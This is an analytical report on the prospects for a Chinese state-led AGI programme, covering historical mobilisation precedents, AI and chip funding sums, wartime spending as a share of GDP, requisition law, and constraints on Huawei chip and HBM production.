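The "new-type" system differs from the old one mainly in the role it gives to markets. The old projects served a few military goals, with the state as the only buyer. The new ones are supposed to cover everything from research to sales, and companies join partly because they expect to profit. According to *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025), a 2025 plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools. In return, they get easier access to capital, contracts and state data.

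Johnson also reports that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should make full use of the new system, which Johnson takes as the start of a mobilised campaign. But the industry ministry responded with plans for datasets, technical standards, tax incentives and wider use of large models in factories, which are ordinary tools of industrial policy.

A more basic doubt is whether the system concentrates resources at all. The IGCC and MERICS brief found no public sign of a short list of top priorities, and no clear pattern in research funding, patents or publications. One attempt to reconstruct the list produced about 50 technologies, far too many for real concentration. However, the science minister has said that the commission approved several major projects, and by Cheung's account only one of them, on minerals deep underground, had become public. The others could include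 something on AI.

### "Two bombs, one satellite"

Chinese leaders who talk about the whole-of-nation system usually have the nuclear programme in mind. After the break with the Soviet Union, the Party set up a Central Special Commission in 1962 under Premier Zhou Enlai, who reported to Mao. Because Zhou also ran the government, he could coordinate 26 ministries and 900 other organisations. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Its economy was very poor, but it managed this by giving substantial funding to only a handful of projects.

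Naughton and colleagues say that such efforts relied heavily on absorbing foreign technology and reverse engineering. Two years later Cheung, a co-author of that paper, wrote that the weapons scientists had mostly done original work because they couldn't get foreign know-how. Both accounts are probably partly right. The Chinese had to work out a great deal for themselves once Soviet help had stopped. But they knew that bombs and rockets could be built, because other countries had built them, whereas nobody knows for certain that AGI can be built.

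The programme also needed very little production. Cheung notes that China's output of strategic weapons stayed low throughout the Mao period, and a few bombs were enough to deter an attack. An AGI programme would be similar in that a laboratory has to train a successful model only once, but running many copies of it takes a great many chips.

The leadership's commitment lasted as long as the threat did. Under Deng Xiaoping, who put economic growth first, funding for strategic technology fell sharply, and even the high-level 863 research programme had what Cheung calls a shoestring budget. Mobilisation returned after Western countries cut off technology in 1989, and again after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The 1999 effort, the 995 programme, produced anti-ship ballistic missiles and stealth fighters, and continues today. China can therefore keep people working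 towards a goal for decades, at least when the goal is military and the leadership still feels threatened.

### Chips, and the trouble with money

In chips, the state has had far more money than Zhou had, but less control over where it went. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, has had three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, with a combined capital of nearly 690 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion. The fund buys shares in chip companies instead of handing out grants, and the government hoped that its managers would choose more carefully than officials had.

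In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained Ding Wenwu, the head of China's state chip investment fund, and several people from the firm that managed its investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that had borrowed heavily and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Local governments also made mistakes. A district government in Wuhan backed Hongxin, which promised a 128 billion yuan factory but closed without starting commercial production.

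These failures came more from a lack of information than from a lack of money. The officials in Wuhan could raise the funds and clear the land, but they couldn't tell a serious chip project from a bad one. A province that funded an AGI laboratory would have the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, because outsiders would find the laboratory's progress harder to check than a chip factory's output.

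The drive also had successes. The chipmaker SMIC produced an advanced processor for Huawei's 2023 phone without the newest foreign machines. In 2018, a Chinese newspaper listed 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, and only 14 were left five years later, according to a Chinese media count that Cheung cites. But in 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering put integrated circuits in its group of sectors furthest behind the world's leaders, and a 2023 update projected that they would still be behind in 2030.

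### Electric cars and solar panels

China's greatest industrial successes of the past twenty years owe much less to central direction. The government began to subsidise electric cars on a large scale in 2009, and China now makes most of the world's electric cars and solar panels. The IGCC and MERICS brief credits much of this success to private entrepreneurs, including some who had returned from abroad with ideas that others had pioneered.

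Local governments did much of the remaining work by competing with each other. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains that provincial and city officials win promotion through visible achievements in the industries that Beijing favours. Each local government tries to attract companies by offering better terms than its neighbours, and officials elsewhere copy whatever works. Provinces that want money from national funds usually have to put in their own as well, which gives them a reason to care about results.

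This rivalry is wasteful, and the Party used its October 2026 guidelines partly to complain about it. But it deals with the information problem as a single programme can't. Nobody in Beijing had to know in advance which car company was best, because drivers decided. Chinese AI currently works in much the same way. Yu quotes an official slogan for it: the government builds the stage, and enterprises put on the show.

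### The AI megaproject

The state has already tried once to apply its project system to AI. Between 2006 and 2020 China ran 16 science and technology "megaprojects", large programmes under central direction. Their results included the Beidou navigation satellites, Huawei's 5G technology and the C919 airliner. The government announced 15 more for the years after 2016 and added AI to them in 2017.

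ChinaTalk says the AI megaproject spent roughly $300 million. The money went to dozens of projects, so the average one received at most about $12.5 million. Beidou's managers could check at any time whether a satellite was in orbit and whether its signal was accurate enough, but "new-generation artificial intelligence" offers no such test. A committee that can't tell which line of research will succeed has good reason to spread its money across many, so the small grants were probably a sensible response to an unclear goal. Most people in 2017 also had no idea how capable large language models would become.

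The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) made a similar point about core technologies in general, arguing that a national drive first needs clear goals because they determine who should lead it and how.

### The secret lithography project

The closest current precedent for a Chinese AGI programme is a secret project in Shenzhen to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and the most advanced chips need EUV light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that the Shenzhen project had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

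The account shows all four parts of state capacity at work. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Former ASML engineers received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. About 100 recent graduates took lithography machines apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each graduate's desk. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and it kept its own teams so isolated that they didn't know what the others were doing. State media have named the commission's head, Ding Xuexiang, as the leader of the wider chip strategy.

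The existence of a state effort to develop EUV machines is now fairly well established, but its progress is not. Reuters relied on unnamed people, mainly two with knowledge of the project, though it also reviewed government recruitment documents and patent filings. Neither Huawei nor the government responded to its questions, and Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) only relayed its findings. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu partly confirmed the report when he told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines. He gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. He also did not confirm the Shenzhen prototype.

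The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Both forecasts could be right, because a prototype can make a few chips long before a factory can depend on it. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019.

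The experts were responding to a different project, an EUV light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The company claims an output of just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds, according to another iXBT article, *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, and that publicizing a prototype can bring in more funding. Ahn Jin-ho, who works in the same field, said China had announced an older kind of lithography machine some years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. A leader trying to judge how close a Chinese laboratory was to AGI would have to allow for the same kind of pressure to show results.

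China is further along with the older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. It has begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei acts as project manager for DUV too. Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps get their machines into factories that would otherwise hesitate to use an unproven tool. The leading machine still depends on lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells such lenses only to ASML.

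Huawei's part in both efforts is surprising given the official theory. Naughton and colleagues quote a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who argued that only the government has enough authority to coordinate work of this kind. In practice, the government seems to have needed a company that understood chips, had its own money and would buy the product. An AGI programme would also need a company like that, and it isn't obvious which one the other companies would accept.

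### What the successes had in common

Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these efforts.

| Effort | Fixed target | Known design to copy | One main customer | Tolerance of cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bombs, one satellite (1962–1970) | Yes | In outline | Yes, the state | Very high | Success |
| Big Fund (since 2014) | Only in part | Yes | No | High | Mixed, with large losses |
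| Electric cars and solar panels | No | Yes | No, millions | Limited, as weak firms could fail | World leadership |
| AI megaproject (from 2017) | No | No | No | Low | Scattered small projects |
| EUV lithography (since about 2019) | Yes | Yes | Nearly: a few chipmakers | Very high | Prototype, no working chips as of December 2025 |

Five cases are few, and such a pattern is easy to find once the results are known. Electric cars and solar panels did very well without a fixed target or a single customer, so the conditions only help to show where central direction works. The IGCC and MERICS brief reaches much the same conclusion from a longer list. According to the brief, the system is likely to do best where China can emulate an established technology, such as high-speed rail or a space station, and lithography may qualify. The brief lists AI among the fields that need companies to take the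 initiative.

AGI in the strong sense has at most two of the four. The state could be its main customer and could decide to tolerate the cost, though the October guidelines suggest it won't. There is no design to copy, and even specialists are unclear about the target. Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI, and American Affairs reports that the central government has so far supported several approaches without choosing between them. A single programme would have to choose one or divide its money, as the AI megaproject did.

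People who believe in scaling can reasonably reply that researchers already know the method and mainly need more computing power. Models' prediction error has fallen quite regularly as compute has grown, so a planner can estimate how much the next increase will reduce it. On this view, AGI is closer to a very large engineering job than to an open scientific question. The state could set a target that an inspector can check, such as a training run of a given size, or a model that matches the best American one on an agreed list of tests. China is also better placed in AI than it was in lithography, where it had to lure engineers away from ASML. Several Chinese companies already train models only months behind the frontier.

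The reply is strong for catching up but weaker for AGI itself, because nobody knows how large a model would have to be, or whether size would be enough. Even for catching up, AI models become outdated faster than chipmaking machines. If China had a working copy of ASML's 2019 machine in 2030, it would still print valuable chips for years, whereas a copy of the best AI model of 2025 is already of little use to anyone trying to lead the field. A state programme would have to keep changing its target every few months, while officials who had staked their careers on the old target defended it.

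If scaling turns out to be enough to reach AGI, chips will be the scarcest input. The whole-of-nation system would then contribute most by continuing its chip work in Shenzhen.

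## State investment now and in a wartime effort

The Chinese state already invests heavily in AI, but the published sums measure different things. Some of the money has reached companies, and some is capital or credit that funds and banks have promised. The largest sum that would come mainly from the government is in a plan it has not published.

| Sum | Status | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
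| More than $184 billion | Invested | 2000–2023 | Shares in AI companies, through government guidance funds |
| 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Committed capital | From 2024 | The third chip fund: chip factories, machines and materials |
| 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Committed capital | From 2025 | A national fund for AI start-ups |
| 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Pledged by the Bank of China | Five years from 2025 | Loans, shares and bonds for companies throughout the AI industry |
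| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Planned, not officially confirmed | Five years | A national network of data centres |
| 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | Official forecast, mainly company money | 2026–2030 | Computing networks of all kinds |

Adding these together would count some money twice. The third chip fund is a partner in the AI fund, for example, and the 2 trillion and 4 trillion yuan figures may overlap.

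### Funds, loans and vouchers

Guidance funds are the oldest of these tools. A national or local government puts in the first money, banks and private investors add theirs, and the managers buy shares in companies that fit the government's priorities. Economists estimate that the Chinese funds invested $184 billion over 24 years, according to a New York Times article cited by the Greek site Enikos. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though the later years probably had far more than the early ones. Most of that period came before large language models. In 2018 the world's most valuable AI start-up was for a time SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company. According to the same article, private funding for AI in the United States was $285 billion in 2025 alone, more than the Chinese funds invested in the whole 24 years.

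At $8.2 billion, the national AI fund is small by current standards. It is smaller than what DeepSeek raised in October 2026, and RAND describes it as money for start-ups. The third chip fund is much larger, at 344 billion yuan, but this is registered capital, which its shareholders, mainly the finance ministry and state banks, pay in over several years. The fund also supports AI only indirectly, and the earlier chip funds lost a good deal of money on bad investments.

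In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of "comprehensive" support, with at least 300 billion yuan in shares and bonds and most of the rest in credit. Most of the money is repayable, so it would not count as state spending on an AGI programme. Borrowers still benefit, because a state bank following national policy may lend at lower rates than a private bank would, or to riskier companies.

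Local governments also give help in kind. The city of Beijing offers companies in one technology park free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos, and other governments issue vouchers that reduce the cost of renting it. RAND thinks such support has sped up Chinese AI, but criticises the inefficient distribution of chips to companies.

### The $295 billion data-centre plan

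In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described something much closer to a state programme. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, and other bodies were drafting a plan for a network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The planners wanted to join the country's scattered data centres into one network by 2028.

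Most of the money would come from state funds for strategic industries and government debt, including ultra-long special treasury bonds, which usually run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would make up the rest. The 2 trillion yuan excludes what companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres, and Bloomberg's sources did not know how the network would work alongside these. Including the electricity grid would bring the total to at least 5 trillion yuan, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

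All of this came from unnamed people, who said the plan was at an early stage and the details could change. The agencies did not comment. The government has since discussed the network at length but has said very little about how much of the cost it will cover.

On 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, gave the first official sum when he said that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new* (2026). He added that the work relies mainly on investment by enterprises. Liu Yuanyuan (刘园园, 2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports that "relevant institutions" estimated the figure, so it is closer to a forecast than a budget.

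The 4 trillion yuan may overlap a good deal with the 2 trillion yuan plan Bloomberg reported, because "enterprises" in Chinese official usage also include state-owned ones. A China Mobile data centre, for example, would count towards the 4 trillion yuan even if the government had paid for much of it. Alternatively, the government may have dropped the idea of paying for most of the network itself. Jiang did not say that the plan had doubled, or that the state and private companies would each invest 2 trillion yuan.

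Company accounts give some idea of who was paying in the first half of 2026. China Mobile, which would be one of the network's main operators, put 15.6 billion yuan into computing networks in that period, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (央视), in *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). That was 6.5 billion more than a year earlier. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was 52.78 billion yuan, more than three times China Mobile's six-month figure. The plan would require an average of 400 billion yuan a year from all its sources. Any such state-funded expansion had hardly begun by the summer.

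The leadership has kept backing the network since then. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the Party and the cabinet included it in their October guidelines. On 16 October, Xi visited Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, one of the main data-centre sites, and called the network an important decision of the Party's central leadership, according to *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报). He also warned there against disorderly expansion, as Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* notes. In November, Vice-Premier He Lifeng asked for more financial support for AI and computing networks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Late that month, three agencies published a communications plan that includes a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing power.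 The financial news service Yicai mentions no sum for it.

There is also little evidence that the rule about domestic technology is being applied in practice. In November, Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* listed Chinese projects worth more than $3 billion that specify Nvidia's restricted chips. One contractor is a subsidiary of the state-owned engineering group Sinomach. These projects amount to only about 1% of the reported plan and may never get their chips. But local governments and state companies would probably have stopped specifying Nvidia chips in their tenders if they had expected Beijing to enforce an 80% rule on them soon.

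A national computing network is going ahead, and companies will probably pay for more of it than Bloomberg's sources expected. The size of the government's contribution is still unknown.

### What share of GDP would count as a wartime effort

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI seldom say how much it should cost. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) define such a project partly by its spending, which would have to reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP. At the height of Apollo, the United States spent about 0.8% of GDP on NASA, including NASA's work outside Apollo.

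China's official GDP for 2025 was about 140 trillion yuan, or $20.6 trillion at the exchange rate of mid-2026, which was roughly 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The calculation is then simple:

- 0.4% of 140 trillion yuan is 0.56 trillion yuan.
- 0.8% of 140 trillion yuan is 1.12 trillion yuan.
- The data-centre plan, at 2 trillion yuan over five years, comes to 0.4 trillion yuan a year, which is 0.29% of GDP.

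US GDP was a little under $31 trillion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $725 billion between them in 2026.

| Effort | Cost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China's reported data-centre plan, average year | 0.4 trillion yuan ($59 billion) | 0.29% |
| A Chinese effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project | 0.56 trillion yuan ($82 billion) | 0.4% |
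| The NDRC's forecast for all computing networks, average year | 0.8 trillion yuan ($118 billion) | 0.57% |
| A Chinese effort on the scale of Apollo | 1.12 trillion yuan ($165 billion) | 0.8% |
| Four US companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.4% |

The reported plan, which Bloomberg calls Beijing's most aggressive so far, would take a smaller share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Even the spending that the NDRC forecasts, most of it by companies, would be a smaller share than Apollo took.

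Bloomberg describes the $725 billion as money for AI, but the four companies spend it all over the world, and part of it goes on ordinary cloud services, offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Comparing the full amount with US GDP therefore makes the share look too high. Berg and Ho put Apollo's share, 0.8% of US GDP, at about $244 billion, so the four companies would still match it if only about a third of their spending went on AI inside the United States. About a sixth would be enough to match the Manhattan Project. The $725 billion also excludes salaries, which the budgets of the two historical projects covered, and spending by every other American AI company.

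Private American spending on AI has already passed the peak spending of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, in peacetime and without a government programme. A Chinese programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost $82 billion a year, less than half of what the four American companies each plan to spend on average. One on the scale of Apollo, at $165 billion, would still fall slightly short of that average. It could overtake one of these companies only by spending the money better or by concentrating more of it on a single model.

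Some of the money would go further in China. Bloomberg notes that Chinese data centres cost less because labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. But it is unclear whether China could get the chips, the most expensive part, at any price. Berg and Ho's estimate of what the money could buy is based on Nvidia's prices and American supply.

China's leaders could spend on a larger scale than Apollo. Matching the American share of 2.4% of GDP would take about 3.3 trillion yuan a year, nearly twice the official defence budget for 2025. A government that believed AGI would decide the balance of power might pay that, but the sum is far beyond anything now planned, and the programme would compete with the armed forces for money.

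The state could also reach a given total more cheaply by directing money that Chinese companies are already spending. If the $70 billion reported for ByteDance's capital spending covers one year, that company alone is spending more than the data-centre plan would in an average year. If the state could make two or three private companies spend their budgets on its project, it could fund an effort the size of the Manhattan Project without issuing bonds.

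### Compulsory powers

The original Manhattan Project's main advantage was its first claim on materials, since many other wartime buyers also had money. Its AAA priority rating put its orders ahead of other customers'. When copper ran short, its managers borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the project's magnets.

The main American law of this kind today is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before any others, though the government still pays for what it orders. The president can also direct where scarce materials and services go. Another part of the act allows loans and guaranteed purchases, so that companies will build factories they would otherwise consider too risky. The government can use these powers in peacetime. Berg and Ho note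 that it invoked the act over 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and they suggest using it to prioritise an AI project's orders for power-plant equipment.

They also suggest requisitioning existing power plants under the act. This is doubtful because Congress let the act's original power to seize property lapse in 1953. The president could still give an AI project priority for electricity or equipment, but taking ownership of a power station would require a different law.

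Once the government activates China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, officials may requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises. A data centre full of AI chips would easily qualify. The state must return what it has taken after use and compensate the owner for losses. Activation also allows special controls on telecommunications, finance, transport and energy.

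The law is less useful for obtaining researchers. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 can be called up for defence service, but the law defines this as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and helping to keep order. Making researchers train a language model in a guarded compound would stretch that definition, although a government at war might do it anyway.

The bigger obstacle is that bringing the law into force requires a public mobilisation order. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, must first decide on general or partial mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The president then issues the order. The Party controls both steps and could complete them within days, but every foreign government would see that something serious was happening. The law would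 therefore be poorly suited to a programme meant to stay secret or to look like economic policy.

China's leaders therefore have stronger powers than the American president, but theirs are intended for a national emergency, while the president's are easy to use in peacetime. Beijing does have other ways to steer resources in peacetime. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes how it has built infrastructure that the market would not have paid for.

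One example is the South-North Water Transfer, which the government launched in 2002 to carry water to the dry north. It went ahead despite local opposition and without evidence that northern cities would pay the full cost. The project was meant to last 50 years, and its estimated total cost of $62 billion is about what the data-centre plan would spend in one year. The state also built power lines from the west to the coast, had state companies bear the costs and compelled eastern provinces to take the electricity whether or not the price suited them. One 1,287-mile line took less than three years to build, while a 732-mile American line took more than 15 years to get from proposal to the start of construction.

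The working paper, which RAND published without peer review, covers well-documented cases with a visible link to national strategy, so it may leave out projects that failed without attracting much attention. But the mechanism it identifies would suit data centres. State-owned companies can build at a loss because the government appoints their managers, and the government can create customers by telling hospitals and city offices to use what the companies have built. China would hardly need its mobilisation law to provide the buildings, cables and power lines for an AGI programme. It would need that law, or some other form of pressure, to obtain machines that belong to private companies.

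### Debt, local finances and a real war

Bloomberg's sources expected the government to borrow for the data-centre plan at a time when debt was already forcing it to spend less elsewhere. In 2025 the central government planned to issue 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds. Paying for an average year of the plan entirely with these bonds would have used nearly a third of that amount. The bonds also pay for railways, water projects and subsidies for replacing old cars and appliances. AI would have to compete with this spending, which voters in a democracy would miss and which Chinese officials value for keeping the economy growing.

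Computing is only one of the "six networks" in the government's infrastructure drive, alongside water, electricity, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. The planning agency, the NDRC, expects related investment of more than 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone, according to Xinhua. Louise Loo of Oxford Economics puts the total for all six at 25 trillion yuan over five years, according to Head Topics' summary of her analysis, *중국 6대 네트워크 건설, 25조 위안 투입 but 성장 한계 명확*. But she counts only about 9 trillion yuan, or 36%, as new. Much of the rest is for projects that governments had already planned. The headline sums for computing may also include some relabelled projects, although the NDRC described its 4 trillion yuan as new investment.

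Loo estimates that if China borrowed the whole 9 trillion yuan, its debt would be about five percentage points of GDP higher by 2030. An Apollo-sized AI effort would cost 5.6 trillion yuan over the same five years, which at the same ratio would add about three points. That would be expensive, but a central government that borrows in its own currency from banks it controls could afford it. Debt would be more likely to make the leaders choose between AI and other projects than to rule out a programme.

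Local governments are in a weaker position. Loo explains that new infrastructure used to raise the price of nearby land, which local governments then sold, borrowing against the income to build more. Now they earn less from land sales and face tighter limits on debt, so a new data centre no longer helps to pay for the next one. Rich coastal provinces could still match money from national funds more easily than poor inland ones, but many of the new data centres are in the inland provinces, where electricity is cheap.

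Some local projects have shifted risk to banks. The developer of a 2.26 billion yuan computing centre in Jilin province expects loans to cover about 80% of the cost, Baptista reports. If the chips never arrive or the centre finds no customers, the lender, quite possibly a state bank, will take much of the loss. Such projects are also less certain than their announced totals suggest. In Ulanqab, 89 data-centre projects have planned investment totalling more than 500 billion yuan, according to Lianhe Zaobao, which is a quarter of the size of the national plan. Companies may take years to build them, or may build only the first stage.

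If a central AGI programme relied on the provinces to pay half, many centres would be left half-finished in provinces that were short of money. Beijing would probably have to finance the main site itself, which would give it more control but put the whole cost on the central budget.

A war could both help and hinder a state-led AGI programme. It would help with funding, because governments at war borrow and tax on a scale they would never try in peacetime. In the last years of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its GDP on the war, and the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP, about one hundredth of that. A Chinese government fighting over Taiwan could order its banks to buy bonds, limit household spending and find 1 trillion yuan for AI without much difficulty.

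But the same spending would buy less in wartime. The armed forces would want missiles, fuel and many of the same engineers, and foreign sanctions would cut both China's export earnings and its imports. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could stop Nvidia from supplying even an American project. The Chinese effort would also need electricity from a grid under threat of attack. If GDP fell, an unchanged programme would look bigger as a share of it.

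War would also remove the legal obstacle to requisition. The government could take over the data centres of Alibaba or ByteDance within weeks, at little immediate cost to the budget. This would not add to China's supply of chips, and the factories, banks and offices that rented those machines would lose their computing power just when the government needed these businesses to keep working.

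## Chips and electricity

A government that borrows a trillion yuan for AI still has to find chips to buy. China can make AI chips, import them, smuggle them in or rent time on machines abroad, but in 2026 its companies are short of computing power even with all four sources combined. China does have plenty of electricity, and it adds more every year.

Researchers measure a stock of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, they take the number of eight-bit operations each type of chip can perform per second, divide it by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it tends to make China's chips look better than they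 are.

### From a design to a working cluster

Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon all design AI chips, so design is not the main obstacle, but what they can design depends on what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's current B300 is rated at 13.5 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, nearly seven times as many as the 950. Epoch expects this gap to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will be Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

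Huawei relies on the chipmaker SMIC to print its circuits onto silicon wafers. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to expose the same layer several times with older equipment. The project in Shenzhen is unlikely to supply EUV machines before 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips.

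Defects add to the problem. In the simplest model, if a wafer has D defects per square centimetre and each die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) has an area of A square centimetres, the share of good dies is e^(−AD). If D were 0.3, about 14% of dies the size of those in Huawei's older Ascend 910C (665 mm²) would work, against about 30% of dies the size of those in the 950 (400 mm²). SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, so these percentages are only illustrative. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank its dies to lose a smaller share of them to defects. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, whereas TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

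Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafers. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of these. Huawei's phone processors and Cambricon's AI chips also need some. Tom's Hardware says Cambricon is aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026.

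The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack memory dies and connect the stack to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. The United States banned HBM sales to China in December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026.

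As of November 2026, no Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The leading candidate, CXMT, has sent Chinese chip designers samples of a fairly recent type, but in tests they performed more like the previous generation. Only about 20% to 30% of what CXMT makes works, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix.

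Huawei has responded by making two versions of the 950. It says both use its own HBM, but Epoch suspects, partly from a purported photograph, that the 950PR has something closer to the slower memory found in phones. Such a chip is good at processing a user's question, which involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data. It is worse at generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's parameters from memory again and again. The 950DT has faster memory and is designed for generating answers.

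The next step is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a single base. Huawei promises that the Ascend 970 will have four times the performance of the 950, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger packages can fail in more ways, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

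Huawei is strongest at the last step, connecting chips into a cluster. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year. All 72 chips in the Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, but in Huawei's largest system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Its performance therefore depends heavily on the software that divides up the work.

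That software is years behind Nvidia's. Epoch says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers sent by Huawei. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but has no current plans to train on them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. Large training runs on Chinese chips are probably possible by now, but DeepSeek, one of the country's best laboratories, still avoids them.

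### What Chinese factories produce

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. That is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's on this measure, or 6% using the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei.

Half of the 1.5 million chips have the slower memory. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 would have Chinese HBM, and that estimate may be too high if CXMT is still struggling to produce it.

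Sales in the first half of the year leave Epoch's total within reach. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Ascend chips (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*), so Huawei would have to ship another 928,000 in the second half to reach that total. Cambricon, Hygon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu together had 19% of a market of 2 million chips, or about 380,000.

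Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Huawei to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, which the Hudson Institute puts at 1% to 2% of American production. Forecasts for the whole Chinese market differ even more, though the forecasters are almost certainly counting different chips. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by 83% in 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push gains* (2026), while IDC expects growth of 19% for AI chips of all kinds.

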